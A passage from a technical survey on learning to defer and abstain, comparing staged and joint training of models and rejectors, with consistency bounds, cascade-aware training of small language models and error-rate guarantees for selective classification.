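$$\frac{1}{d(\mathcal{H})+1}\;\le\;\Delta\;\le\;\frac{d(\mathcal{R})}{d(\mathcal{H})}.$$

The lower bound implies a worst-case accuracy loss of at least 10 percentage points for a model class of dimension 9 and at least one point for dimension 99.

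#### Where the lower limit comes from

The simplest case is a model that must give the same answer to every input, which has a VC dimension of 1. Suppose the right answer is "yes" on 51% of cases and "no" on 49%, and the expert is right only on the "yes" cases. Trained alone, the model always answers "yes". It is wrong on the "no" cases, where the expert is wrong too, so no deferral rule can help. Trained jointly with the deferral rule, the model always answers "no", the rule defers the "yes" cases to the expert, and the system makes no mistakes. The gap in error rate is 0.49, close to the theorem's limit of one half.

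The general proof uses $d(\mathcal{H})+1$ points, labeled so that no model in the class gets them all right, but for any $d(\mathcal{H})$ of them, some model gets all of those right. The points are almost equally common, but the first is slightly more common than the rest and the last slightly less. A model trained alone gets the last point wrong, because that minimizes its error rate. If the expert is right on the first point but also wrong on the last, the staged system errs on about $1/(d(\mathcal{H})+1)$ of cases. The jointly trained model gets the first point wrong instead, and the rule defers that point to the expert.

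Charusaie and colleagues state the lower limit for every class, but some classes have no such set of points. One example is the class of models that can answer freely on $d$ particular inputs and must answer "no" on all others. Its VC dimension is $d$, yet getting one input right never requires an error on another. Ordinary training finds the best answer these models can give on every input, so freezing them loses no accuracy. Models with flat decision boundaries do face such trade-offs between inputs, and practical networks of limited size presumably do too.

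#### Why the upper limit is less reassuring

For the upper limit, Charusaie and colleagues chose model and rule classes that suit staged learning. Each model can answer "yes" on at most $d(\mathcal{H})$ inputs, and each rule can defer at most $d(\mathcal{R})$ inputs. Deferring an input can free the jointly trained model to answer "yes" on another, so it gains at most $d(\mathcal{R})$ extra "yes" answers. The staged model already answers "yes" where doing so prevents the most errors, so it misses only the least valuable "yes" answers. If $d(\mathcal{H})$ amounts total at most 1, the smallest $d(\mathcal{R})$ of them total at most $d(\mathcal{R})/d(\mathcal{H})$.

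Ordinary classes can do much worse. Flat boundaries over 1,000 measurements have a VC dimension of 1,001, while a rule that applies one threshold to one measurement, in either direction, has a dimension of 2, a ratio of about 0.002. But suppose the cases form three clusters in a row, with correct answers "yes", "no" and "yes". A flat boundary can get any two clusters right but never all three, so the construction from the lower limit still loses accuracy on almost a third of all cases.

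Charusaie and colleagues conclude that joint training helps less when the model class is much richer than the rejector class. This is reasonable to expect, but the theorem guarantees it only for classes chosen so that it holds.

#### Inherited models

The theorem also assumes that the frozen model is the best in its class on the task at hand. A task-trained first stage comes close to meeting this condition. An inherited model need not, so its cost of freezing has two parts:

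$$L_{\text{inherited}}-L_{\text{joint}}=\big(L_{\text{inherited}}-L_{\text{staged}}\big)+\big(L_{\text{staged}}-L_{\text{joint}}\big).$$

The theorem covers only the last bracket. The other bracket can be large, as with the model that erred on 40% of group A. It can also be negative, because an inherited model may come from a far richer class than any the developer could train. A frontier model that erred on 2% of group A would give a loss of 0.052, compared with 0.058 for the retrained small model. In principle, retraining the same model should not increase the loss, but replacing it with a smaller one that the developer controls may.

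### Larger models and missing expert labels

Charusaie and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, with a simulated expert who was always right on five of the ten classes and guessed on the others. The model and the rejector were each a small four-layer image network. In the staged system, a separate network learned to predict the expert's errors, and the system deferred when the expert seemed more likely to be right than the model. The joint system used Mozannar and Sontag's loss, with the weight $\alpha$ tuned on validation data.

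The researchers then enlarged the model, keeping the rejector the same size, and the advantage of joint training shrank as the model grew. The bound explains this, since a larger network can learn the classes it has to keep without giving up the others. But Charusaie and colleagues acknowledge that the number of parameters is only a rough proxy for the VC dimension. Some of the gap may also come from the staged rule, which compared two separately estimated probabilities and would be less accurate if either was badly calibrated.

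In another experiment, only some of the images had answers from the expert. The staged system trained its model on every image and used expert answers only to train the rejector, while the joint system trained only on images with expert answers. Staged learning was more accurate when most of the images lacked expert answers. A hybrid that trained first on all the images and then jointly on the smaller set did better than joint learning alone, but it still did worse than staged learning when expert answers were scarce.

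Charusaie and colleagues proved error bounds that help to explain this result. In the bound for staged learning, the term for the model shrinks with the number of ordinary labelled cases. In the bound for joint learning, it shrinks only with the number of cases that have expert answers. Such terms typically shrink with the square root of the sample size, so with 50,000 ordinary labels and 500 expert answers, the term for joint learning would be about ten times as large. They assume that the model class contains the best possible classifier, in which case freezing the model has no disadvantage to offset this benefit.

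Joint learning can catch up if the developer chooses which cases to show the expert. In the method Charusaie and colleagues propose, the developer starts with many candidate descriptions of where the expert errs. The developer asks the expert about cases on which the candidates disagree, discards the candidates that turn out wrong, and uses a surviving one to fill in the missing expert answers. The developer then trains the model and the rule together on the completed data.

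If $\epsilon$ is the error the developer will accept, the number of expert answers needed grows roughly with $\log(1/\epsilon)$, compared with about $1/\epsilon^2$ when cases are picked at random. In a one-dimensional simulation, the method reached a similar error with fewer expert answers than staged or joint learning. But the theory requires a candidate that predicts the expert's errors perfectly, and a model and rule that together make no errors, so the saving with a real radiologist would probably be smaller.

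### When two-stage training did better

Two-stage training also beat one-stage training in experiments on abstention. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, Anqi Mao's doctoral thesis, compares a two-stage method with two one-stage losses, one by Mozannar and Sontag and a later one by Cao, Cai and colleagues. The abstention loss counts each wrong answer as 1 and each refusal as $c$.

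| Abstention loss | Two-stage | One-stage |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.94% | 1.61% to 2.22% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.23% | 10.40% to 14.99% |

With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, joint training could not have lost, because the two-stage system's model and rule are among the pairs it can choose from. Real training minimises a surrogate loss on a limited sample. For abstention, Mozannar and Sontag's loss becomes

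$$-\log p_y(x)-(1-c)\log p_\perp(x).$$

When the right label is certain, the ideal outputs are $1/(2-c)$ for that label and $(1-c)/(2-c)$ for refusing. With $c=0.05$, these are 0.51 and 0.49, so a small estimation error can make the network refuse a case it has learned. The first stage of the two-stage method uses ordinary cross-entropy, whose ideal output for the same label is 1. This difference is probably part of the explanation, but its effect can't be separated from those of other differences between the methods using the thesis's results table.

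Joint training also could not have helped much on SVHN, because even a perfect system, with a loss of zero, would have improved on the two-stage result by only 0.94 points. A larger improvement was possible on CIFAR-100, but the one-stage losses did not produce it.

These results are still for task-trained models, because the first stage trained the predictor on the benchmark. *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention* (2023), which introduced the method, recommends it for teaching a large pre-trained model to abstain without retraining. Yet its procedure also starts by training the predictor, as does the one in *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* (2023), where the rejector has its own family of functions. The experiments suggest that freezing a model that has learned its task well may not reduce accuracy in practice.

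### Retraining a small language model for its cascade

In a cascade of language models, the developer may control the small model but not the large one. Wang, Augenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade-Aware Training of Language Models*, fine-tuned the small model for its role and left the large one fixed. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in a reference answer $y$. Cascade-aware training leaves out some of the tokens:

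$$-\sum_i \alpha_i \log p_S(y_i\mid x,y_{<i}),$$

where $p_S$ is the small model's probability for the next token. The weight $\alpha_i$ is 1 if either model's top prediction for that token is correct, and 0 if both are wrong. The small model stops spending capacity on tokens that even the large model can't predict.

The small model here still trains on tokens that only the large model gets right, whereas the retrained model in the running example dropped the cases that the expert handled well. The tokens the small model drops are closer to the noisy labels that make a confidence threshold unreliable, and deferring on them would not help either.

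Wang and colleagues tested cascade-aware training on more than 60 tasks with two of Google's PaLM 2 models, Gecko and the larger Otter. Gecko deferred to Otter when the average log-probability of its answer was too low. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, cascade-aware training raised accuracy by about two points for the same computation. The saving at equal accuracy is less clear, because Wang and colleagues report it as 13% of computation in the text and 50% in a figure caption. In the caption they also report 13% fewer deferred requests, which is probably what the lower figure refers to.

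They then split the cascade's accuracy into the parts that came from kept cases and from deferred cases. The deferred part was about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning, so the whole gain came from the kept cases, as the bound would predict. On MultiRC, a reading task, the new small model was better even without deferral, perhaps because the loss had filtered out bad labels. On ReCoRD, another reading task, the two small models were equally accurate alone, and the new one did better only when the system deferred some cases, which looks more like specialisation than general improvement.

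Much of the gain on translation likewise came from a better small model. Wang and colleagues also combined cascade-aware training with distillation, in which the small model learns to imitate the large model's probabilities. The combination usually helped, but the gain was smaller than that of cascade-aware training over ordinary fine-tuning.

The baseline in all these tests was the same small model, fine-tuned on the same tasks in the usual way. The two points on SuperGLUE therefore measure how much a model fine-tuned on the tasks loses when it isn't trained for the cascade. A model that wasn't fine-tuned on the tasks would probably lose more.

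#### Gatekeeper

Retraining can also make the small model's confidence a better guide to its mistakes. Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What I Don't Know*, start with a model that has already learned the task and fine-tune it with a loss called Gatekeeper. For each example the loss is

$$\begin{cases}\alpha\,\big(-\log p_y(x)\big) & \text{if the model is right,}\\ (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,\text{uniform}\big) & \text{if the model is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

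The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence term is lowest when the model spreads its probability evenly over all the answers. The loss therefore makes the model more confident where it is right and less confident where it is wrong. A lower $\alpha$ puts more weight on reducing confidence in wrong answers. For text, the loss applies to each token.

Rabanser and colleagues tested image classifiers, vision-language models, and a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma that deferred to a 7-billion-parameter version. They scored each rule by the share of the possible improvement over random deferral that it achieved, from 0 for a random rule to 1 for a perfect one. Low values of $\alpha$ raised this score but usually lowered the small model's own accuracy. On two sets of school science questions, the score improved by factors of 7 and 10.

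Those factors leave out the accuracy that the small model lost. From the definitions in the paper, the accuracy of the cascade, averaged over all deferral rates, is

$$\frac{p_S+p_L}{2}\;+\;s\,\frac{p_S\,(p_L-p_S)}{2},$$

where $p_S$ and $p_L$ are now the accuracies of the small and large models and $s$ is the deferral score. Suppose the large model is right 90% of the time. A small model with 80% accuracy and a score of 0.3 gives an average of 86.2%. If retraining doubles the score to 0.6 but cuts the small model's accuracy to 70%, the average falls to 84.2%. Rabanser and colleagues are open about the trade-off and recommend choosing $\alpha$ to balance the two.

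A developer with a frozen model may still be able to get some of Gatekeeper's benefit. Gatekeeper works largely by improving the order in which the system defers cases, and a separate rejector can do that without changing the model. Rabanser and colleagues did not compare Gatekeeper with a trained rejector, but they did try prompts that asked the model to lower its confidence or to answer "N" when unsure, and neither reliably helped. The Gemma models had also been fine-tuned on each task, so this too is evidence about task-trained models. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) points out that research on cascades has mostly used clean, familiar data, and the better confidence scores may not hold up on corrupted inputs.

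### Training a classifier on top of a frozen model

A developer who can't change a model can still train a small classifier on its output. *Is the acquisition worth the cost?* (Regol, Cotnareanu and colleagues, 2025), a NeurIPS paper, treats foundation models as sources of features for such classifiers. The first classifier uses features that are easy to obtain, and either classifies the case or passes it to a second classifier, which uses those features and some additional ones. The developer trains both classifiers together, with a consistent loss that includes a penalty for acquiring the additional features.

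*Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (Liu, Regol and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to any number of models. In the experiments, each language model writes an answer to a multiple-choice question. A separate embedding model converts the question and the answer into lists of 768 numbers, and a small network uses those numbers to choose an option. The language models stay frozen, and the method needs only their text. A customer of a frontier laboratory could therefore use it on tasks with a fixed set of answers, although the small network can't supply knowledge that is missing from the question and the model's answer.

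One experiment compared joint training with FrugalGPT and TREACLE, two methods that learn only when to move on to the next model. It used CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 32 and 72 billion parameters.

| | Error rate | Average cost | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training, new loss | 16.3% | 0.034 | 0.197 |
| Joint training, cross-entropy | 18.7% | 0.033 | 0.220 |
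| TREACLE | 19.5% | 0.033 | 0.228 |
| FrugalGPT | 22.0% | 0.035 | 0.255 |

If the results are taken at face value, training only the rule raises the error rate by between 0.031 and 0.058. But the choice of loss matters too, since joint training with cross-entropy does only slightly better than TREACLE. The test set also seems to be tiny. All four error rates are whole multiples of 1/123, which suggests that it has 123 questions and that the new method's lead over TREACLE would be four questions.

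The table is also a poor measure of how far the best frozen system falls short of the best retrained one. In a related experiment on the same dataset, the classifier that used the 32-billion-parameter model was right on 91% of questions. Using that model for every question would cost 0.05 per question. If the accuracy carried over, the total loss would be about 0.14, which is lower than any figure in the table. FrugalGPT and TREACLE could not have chosen this policy because their target budget was 0.03, but the jointly trained systems could have.

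In a synthetic test by Liu, Regol and colleagues, the router was further from its best performance than the classifiers were. The classifiers levelled off early in training, while the router needed many more labelled cases. The researchers then corrected the router without retraining anything, using the strongest classifier to guess the answers to unlabelled cases and a smaller labelled set to measure how misleading those guesses were. They changed a routing decision only if a confidence interval indicated that the new choice was no worse.

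With 2,000 labelled cases, half of them reserved for the correction, and 20,000 unlabelled cases, the procedure fixed 10.65% of the routing decisions and made 1.45% wrong. It works just as well on frozen models, so a developer with few labels may gain more from improving the deferral rule than from access to the weights.

### Estimating the loss for a frontier model

None of these experiments involved retraining a frontier model, so none measures how much accuracy a customer loses by using a frozen one. The small language models that researchers retrained were PaLM 2 Gecko and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma. Liu, Regol and colleagues used models as large as Llama 3 405B, but kept them frozen. To measure the loss directly, someone with the weights, which for a closed model means the laboratory, would have to train the same model twice, once for accuracy alone and once to work with a particular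 expert.

A developer can still use held-out records to set an upper bound on the loss. If a retrained system would defer the same cases, it could improve only on the cases the model keeps, so the loss is at most the frozen model's error on those cases. In the running example, the bound is 0.06 and the actual loss from freezing is 0.042. The loss could exceed this bound if retraining made the model good enough to handle some of the deferred cases.

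If a frontier model errs on 2% of the cases it keeps, the accuracy lost must be less than two percentage points. The loss could be serious for a model that errs on 20% of the cases in some specialised field. The developer could then train a small open-weight model on the kept cases and compare the two models on fresh ones. If the small model makes fewer mistakes, the avoidable loss is at least the difference between them, and the small model can take over the kept cases.

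## Which learning guarantees survive when the model is fixed

Most of the losses described so far are consistent, but consistency only describes what happens when training minimizes the surrogate loss exactly over all functions. Real training stops slightly above the minimum and uses a network that can represent only some functions. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, point out that consistency covers neither situation. It gives no rate, so the true error could fall arbitrarily slowly as the surrogate loss approaches its minimum.

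### Bounds for a given class of models

An $\mathcal{H}$-consistency bound is a stronger guarantee. Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of models that the developer can actually train, such as all networks of one design. For every model in $\mathcal{H}$ and every distribution of cases, the bound has the form

$$\text{excess error}\;\le\;\Gamma(\text{excess surrogate loss}),$$

where both excesses are relative to the best model in $\mathcal{H}$, and $\Gamma$ is an increasing function that starts at zero. For cross-entropy, Mao and colleagues proved a bound with $\Gamma(t)=\sqrt{2t}$, apart from a correction described below.

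The square root comes from inputs where two labels are almost equally likely. Suppose the labels have probabilities 0.55 and 0.45, and the network gives each 0.50, with the tie going to the wrong one. The excess error is 0.10, but the excess cross-entropy is only 0.005, and $\sqrt{2\times0.005}=0.10$. In general, if the better label leads by $\beta$, this mistake has an excess cross-entropy of

$$\tfrac{1+\beta}{2}\log(1+\beta)+\tfrac{1-\beta}{2}\log(1-\beta)\;\ge\;\tfrac{\beta^2}{2}.$$

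Mao and colleagues also proved that no bound of this kind can beat the expression on the left.

*A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024) shows that the same square-root bound applies to the smooth losses that developers normally use to train networks. With two labels, piecewise-linear losses such as the hinge loss $\max(0,1-z)$ have a linear bound instead. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026) presents smooth losses that also have linear bounds, so developers may not always have to choose between the two properties.

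### The minimisability gap

The correction arises because one model has to handle every input. The minimisability gap is the average loss of the best single model in $\mathcal{H}$, minus the average loss if the developer could pick the best model in $\mathcal{H}$ for each input. The full bound adds this gap to the excess on both sides, measured in errors on the left and in surrogate loss on the right.

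The three equal clusters from the last section have correct answers "yes", "no" and "yes", and the model can draw only one flat boundary. For each cluster, some boundary gives the right answer, but every boundary gets at least one cluster wrong, so the gap in errors is 1/3. Giving "yes" a probability of 2/3 everywhere minimizes cross-entropy, and the gap in cross-entropy is 0.637. Even for a perfectly trained model, the bound on the excess error is therefore $\sqrt{2\times0.637}-1/3\approx0.79$. The true excess is zero, because always answering "yes" is as accurate as any flat boundary. So the bound is not very informative when the model class is too small for the task.

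The minimisability gap is zero if $\mathcal{H}$ contains the ideal predictor. It is never larger than the more familiar approximation error, which compares the best model in $\mathcal{H}$ with the best function of any kind. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* gives an example with the exponential loss $e^{-z}$ and a cap on the model's scores. If no score can exceed 2, every case has a loss of at least $e^{-2}\approx0.135$, even when its label is certain. That amount counts towards the approximation error but not the minimisability gap.

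### The guarantee for the rejector

When any model $h$ is fixed and only the rejector is trained, the rejector loss from the two-stage methods is $A+B$ times the logistic loss for a binary classification problem in which "defer" has probability $A/(A+B)$. As before, $A$ and $B$ are the average costs of acting and deferring on cases that look alike. The excess deferral loss is also $A+B$ times the excess error in that problem, so a bound for ordinary classification gives a bound for deferral.

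*Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* proves this for abstention, and in 2025 Mao and colleagues proved it for a model and an expert who makes mistakes. Leaving out the gaps, their bound is

$$L(h,r)-\min_{r'\in\mathcal{R}}L(h,r')\;\le\;C_{\max}\,\Gamma\!\left(\frac{t_r}{C_{\min}}\right),$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of available rejectors and $t_r$ is the rejector's excess surrogate loss. $C_{\max}$ adds the upper limits of the two costs, and $C_{\min}$ adds their lower limits.

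The theorem assumes nothing about $h$'s training, so it applies to inherited and task-trained models, whether they have open weights or return only text. But its guarantee is relative to the best rule in $\mathcal{R}$. If the rejector uses only the model's confidence, good training brings it close to the best rule based on confidence, which may be much worse than the best rule based on the whole input. *Regression with Multi-Expert Deferral* proves a similar theorem for models that predict numbers.

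### The guarantee for the whole system

A developer also wants to know how far the finished system is from the best model and rule together. For abstention, *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* bounds that distance by

$$\Gamma_1(t_h)\;+\;(1+c)\,\Gamma_2\!\left(\frac{t_r}{c}\right),$$

where $t_h$ is the model's excess surrogate loss on the task. The proof first replaces the rejector with the best one for $h$, then replaces $h$ with the best model, much like the earlier bound on the cost of freezing. More deferral records can shrink $t_r$. They can't change $t_h$, so for a frozen model the first term is a constant.

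That constant can be positive even for a model that ordinary training could not improve, because the full theorem includes the minimisability gap. In the example from the last section, the frozen model errs on 10% of group A and 30% of group B, and the retrained one on 3% and 50%. Suppose these are the only two models available. The frozen model has the lower overall error, 0.18, so its excess error is zero. Picking the better model for each group would give $0.6\times0.03+0.4\times0.30=0.138$. The gap is therefore $0.18-0.138=0.042$, the same amount by which freezing raised the system's loss. The VC-dimension results measure this kind of loss in the worst case.

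Narasimhan and colleagues proved a parallel bound for deferral:

$$\psi(t_r)\;+\;\Big(\text{error of }h-\text{lowest error of any classifier}\Big),$$

where $\psi$ is an increasing function that starts at zero. The model's term is a plain difference in error rates, so it makes sense for a model that reports no probabilities, whereas $t_h$ does not. The lowest possible error is usually unknown, but the term can't exceed the model's own error rate, which a developer can measure.

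This bound also includes errors on deferred cases. Suppose the best possible classifier errs on 3% of group A and 20% of group B. The frozen model's excess error is then $0.6\times0.07+0.4\times0.10=0.082$. Only the 0.042 from group A affects the system, because the expert handles group B either way.

Narasimhan and colleagues have a separate bound for threshold correction, which compares estimates of the two error rates and trains no rejector:

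$$(1+c)\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k|\eta_k(x)-\pi_k(x)|\Big]\;+\;2\,\mathbb{E}\big[|e_m(x)-\epsilon(x)|\big].$$

The first part of the bound comes from error in the label probabilities, and the second from error in the expert's estimated error rate. With two labels whose probabilities are each off by 0.05, an expert estimate that is off by 0.03, and $c=0.05$, the bound is $0.105+0.06=0.165$. Halving the estimation errors would halve the bound. When the model is frozen, recalibration can reduce the first part only as far as the model's scores allow, and better records of the expert reduce only the second part.

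### How loose the rejector's term is

Suppose training has brought the rejector's surrogate loss to within 0.001 of the minimum, and abstaining has a cost of 0.05. With $\Gamma_2(t)=\sqrt{2t}$, the second term of the abstention bound is

$$1.05\times\sqrt{2\times0.001/0.05}=0.21.$$

If the expert makes mistakes, acting costs between 0 and 1 and deferring costs between 0.05 and 1.05. The 2025 bound on excess loss is then $2.05\times0.2=0.41$. In the running example, the best rule has a loss of 0.10 and the worst has a loss of 0.27, so no rule's excess loss is more than 0.17 and the bound doesn't exclude any rule.

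Much of this looseness comes from the constants. The bound multiplies by the largest possible total cost and divides by the smallest, although no single case has both. For the logistic loss, a direct calculation avoids the problem. The excess on cases that look alike is at most

$$(A+B)\sqrt{\frac{2t}{A+B}}=\sqrt{2(A+B)\,t},$$

and averaging over all cases gives at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathbb{E}[A+B]\,t_r}$. In the running example, the average of $A+B$ is 0.37, which gives 0.027 instead of 0.41. For abstention the sum never exceeds 1.05, so the excess is at most 0.046 and can never reach 0.21. This form also works when consulting the expert is free. The published bounds can then require division by zero, and the theorem of Narasimhan and colleagues assumes that deferring always costs something.

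Even 0.027 is an overestimate when few cases are near the threshold. Mao and colleagues show that if such cases are rare enough, the bound for a smooth loss moves from a square-root towards a linear dependence on the surrogate excess. In the running example, the nearest group is 0.15 from the threshold, so no cases are close to it. If the rejector gives every case in a group the same score, a wrong decision requires a surrogate excess of at least 0.020 for group A and 0.021 for group B. Such a rejector therefore makes the best decision for every group if its surrogate loss is within 0.001 of the minimum.

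The bound on the deferral loss depends on sample size through the surrogate excess, which in the usual theory shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of records. Because the bound uses the square root of that excess, it shrinks only as the inverse fourth root, so halving it takes sixteen times as many records. Developers can use these theorems to choose a loss, but a held-out sample gives a much better estimate of a particular system's error.

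### Why many joint losses fail

One-stage training aims at the best pair of model and rule, and its guarantees are harder to obtain. For abstention with a separate rejector, a natural joint loss is

$$\ell(h,x,y)\,e^{-r(x)}+\Psi(c)\,e^{r(x)},$$

where a positive $r(x)$ means "reject", $\ell$ is a loss for ordinary classification and $\Psi$ is an increasing function. *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* proves that no consistency bound exists unless $\ell$ meets a strict condition.

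At the optimum, the rejector rejects an input when the lowest average value of $\ell$ for that input exceeds $\Psi(c)$. It should reject when the chance of error exceeds $c$. These rules agree only if the lowest average value of $\ell$ depends only on the probability of the most likely label, but for cross-entropy it depends on the probabilities of all the labels.

| | First input | Second input |
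|---|---|---|
| Label probabilities | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Lowest chance of error | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Lowest cross-entropy | 0.69 | 1.23 |

If the penalty for abstaining is 0.45, the system should reject the first input and answer the second. But the first has the lower cross-entropy, so any cut-off that rejects it also rejects the second. This problem did not arise in the original work by Cortes and colleagues because, with only two labels, the probability of the most likely label determines the probability of the other.

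The two-stage loss avoids the problem by replacing $\ell$ with an indicator of the model's actual mistakes, $\mathbf{1}[h(x)\neq y]$, whose average is exactly the probability of error. One-stage training can't do this because the indicator gives no useful gradient for improving the model. A fixed model needs no gradient, so the indicator can be recorded as a constant for each example. A developer who instead used the frozen model's cross-entropy in the second stage could lose the guarantee.

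Three choices of $\ell$ meet the condition, but each is awkward to train. The simplest is the mean absolute error, $1-p_y(x)$. Its slope with respect to the right label's score is $p_y(1-p_y)$, which is about 0.01 for an untrained network with 100 labels, compared with 0.99 for cross-entropy, so learning starts very slowly. Its bound also grows with the number of labels $n$, as $2n\sqrt{t}$ for a small surrogate excess $t$, which gives 6.3 when $n=100$ and $t=0.001$. The second is a version of the hinge loss that requires the scores to add up to zero, which conflicts with the usual softmax. The third, the margin loss, isn't convex, so training can get stuck.

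The negative result doesn't apply to losses that treat "defer" as an extra label. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) proves bounds for a family of such losses. In Mao's thesis, the bound for the logarithmic version with $n_e$ experts is $\sqrt{2}\,(n_e+1)\sqrt{t}$ when $\mathcal{H}$ is rich enough, where $t$ is the surrogate excess. At $t = 0.001$, the bound is 0.09 for one expert and 0.49 for ten. Montreuil and colleagues estimate label probabilities separately from each expert's usefulness. The constant in their one-stage bound does not grow with the number of experts if the weight on each expert stays fixed.

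An extra label has a different drawback when the model class is small. *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* gives an example in which one line separates random labels from predictable ones, and another separates the two labels on the predictable side. A linear model with a separate linear rejector solves this perfectly. With three linear scores, the system abstains where the third score is highest, and that region can't match the required half of the plane.

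### Realisable consistency

A bound can guarantee very little for a small class, so researchers also look for realisable consistency, which means that training finds a model and rule with zero deferral loss whenever the available classes contain such a pair. Realisable consistency and ordinary consistency are independent, in that neither implies the other.

Mozannar and Sontag's loss lacks realizable consistency. When the expert is right, the loss is $-\log p_y-\log p_\perp$, which is at least $2\log2\approx1.39$ because the two probabilities can't add up to more than one. Even a perfect system therefore has a positive surrogate loss, and reducing that loss in a small network may introduce real mistakes. The 2024 losses of Mao and colleagues remove this conflict. When the cost of deferring is the expert's error, they also have $\mathcal{H}$-consistency bounds, with a square-root bound for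 the logarithmic version and a linear one for the version that uses the mean absolute error. In 2025 Mao and colleagues extended the family to several experts and proved a bound for the mean-absolute-error version. The warning about slow training applies to that version, but with two specialists it was still 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points more accurate than the better of two older one-stage losses on four image datasets.

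In two-stage training, realisable consistency concerns only the rejector. If some available rule always picks an option with zero cost, training must find such a rule. The two-stage loss from 2023 lacks this property when costs depend on the expert's errors. Like Mozannar and Sontag's loss, it penalises the rejector for not giving all the probability to the model and also for not giving it all to the expert when both are right. With one expert, the 2025 loss is the rejector loss of Narasimhan and colleagues, which gives records where both are right no weight. It therefore has realisable consistency as well as a bound. The property matters mainly when consulting the expert has no fixed cost, since a system that defers cannot otherwise reach zero loss.

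With more than two options, the 2025 proof of realisable consistency needs a much stronger assumption, that at most one option is right on any case. Mao and colleagues call their assumptions natural, and they may be for specialists in separate fields, but if three options are each right 90% of the time and err independently, two or more are right on 97% of cases. When exactly two are right, the loss gives the third option a negative weight. In the logarithmic version, training can then lower the loss without limit by pushing that option's probability towards zero. In tests on four image datasets with specialised experts, training with the new loss gave accuracy 0.2 to 0.8 points higher than training with the 2023 loss.

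Ordinary consistency is easier to keep with many experts. In their work on expert advice, Montreuil and colleagues prove a consistency bound for a router that chooses among any number of fixed experts. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues described the 2025 analysis as the most general they knew of for learning to defer.

### What changes when the model is frozen

Freezing the model removes the guarantee that training will find the best pair of model and rejector. In the earlier example of a model that must give the same answer to every input, a perfect pair exists, and a one-stage loss with realisable consistency would find it. If the model is already frozen on the wrong answer, no rejector can make the pair perfect.

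Mao's thesis proves that a complete two-stage system can have realisable consistency, but only if the cost of deferring is constant, whether or not the expert is wrong. If that cost is positive, a loss of zero means the model makes no mistakes on its own, so it doesn't need a rejector. The proof also requires the first stage to minimise a loss on the task, which excludes inherited models.

The rejector's guarantee still holds when the model is fixed. For any frozen model, training the rejector with a consistent loss on enough records brings it close to the best rejector available for that model. If a provider replaces the model, the developer can run the new one on the same cases and refit the rejector without consulting the expert again, and the same guarantee applies to the new model.

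This guarantee is also easier to obtain than its one-stage counterpart. The rejector chooses between two actions however many labels the task has, so its bound has no factor for the number of labels. The logistic loss works without special conditions and is convex in the rejector's score. If the developer trains the first stage, ordinary cross-entropy is enough for that stage as well.

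## Promising an error rate in use

Consistency theorems compare a rule with the best one available, but they don't establish how often the finished system will be wrong. A hospital would rather have a limit, such as "the model errs on at most 5% of the cases it keeps". A developer can support such a limit for any fixed model by checking its answers on labelled cases not used to build the model or the rule. This requires the model's answers and a score that ranks them, such as its confidence or a rejector's output, but no access to the weights. The method also works for a poor model, although it will keep few cases.

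### Fifty-nine cases without an error

Suppose the developer has already fixed a threshold, and on a fresh sample the model keeps 59 cases and gets them all right. If its true error rate on kept cases were 5%, the chance of seeing no errors would be $0.95^{59}\approx0.048$, and a higher error rate would make that chance even smaller. The developer can therefore claim "at most 5% errors" with 95% confidence, meaning that a developer who follows this procedure will make a false claim in at most 5% of samples. With 58 cases the chance would be 0.051, just above the 5% limit.

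The same reasoning works when the sample contains errors. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, use an exact bound. If the model errs on $k$ of $n$ kept cases, the upper limit $b$ on its error rate is the solution of

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,b^j(1-b)^{n-j}=\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of a false claim. The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer errors when the true rate is $b$. A limit of 5% at 95% confidence requires the following samples.

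| Errors among the kept cases | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept cases needed | 59 | 93 | 124 | 153 | 181 |

Four errors in 181 cases is a rate of 2.2%, so the observed rate has to be well below the limit.

### Trying many thresholds on one sample

The calculation assumes that the developer chose the threshold before looking at the sample. In practice, a developer wants to try several and use the one that keeps the most cases. Suppose 20 candidate rules each keep a separate set of 59 cases, and each has a true error rate just over 5%. Each rule has about a 4.8% chance of making no errors on its sample, but the chance that at least one rule makes none is about 63%. Different thresholds on the same score keep overlapping cases, so the chance of a false claim is smaller, but it can still be well above 5%.

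The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides $\delta$ by the number of attempts. With 20 attempts, each test has a $\delta$ of 0.25%, and a sample with no errors needs 117 kept cases instead of 59. The correction is valid however much the kept cases overlap.

Geifman and El-Yaniv use a binary search to test fewer thresholds. They sort the sample by confidence and test a threshold in the middle. If the bound is below the limit, they try a lower threshold, and otherwise a higher one. A sample of 5,000 cases takes 13 steps, each with a $\delta$ one thirteenth of the total. Their proof treats these thresholds as fixed in advance, although each one depends on earlier results from the same sample. The claim still holds if lowering the threshold always raises the true error rate, but the proof doesn't cover a score that ranks cases so badly that the rate sometimes falls as the threshold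 is lowered.

They tested the method on an image network that erred on about 6.5% of CIFAR-10 photographs, with $\delta$ set to 0.1%. With an error limit of 1%, the system kept 78.6% of the separate test images and erred on 0.92% of those. With a limit of 5%, it kept 96.0% and erred on 4.86%.

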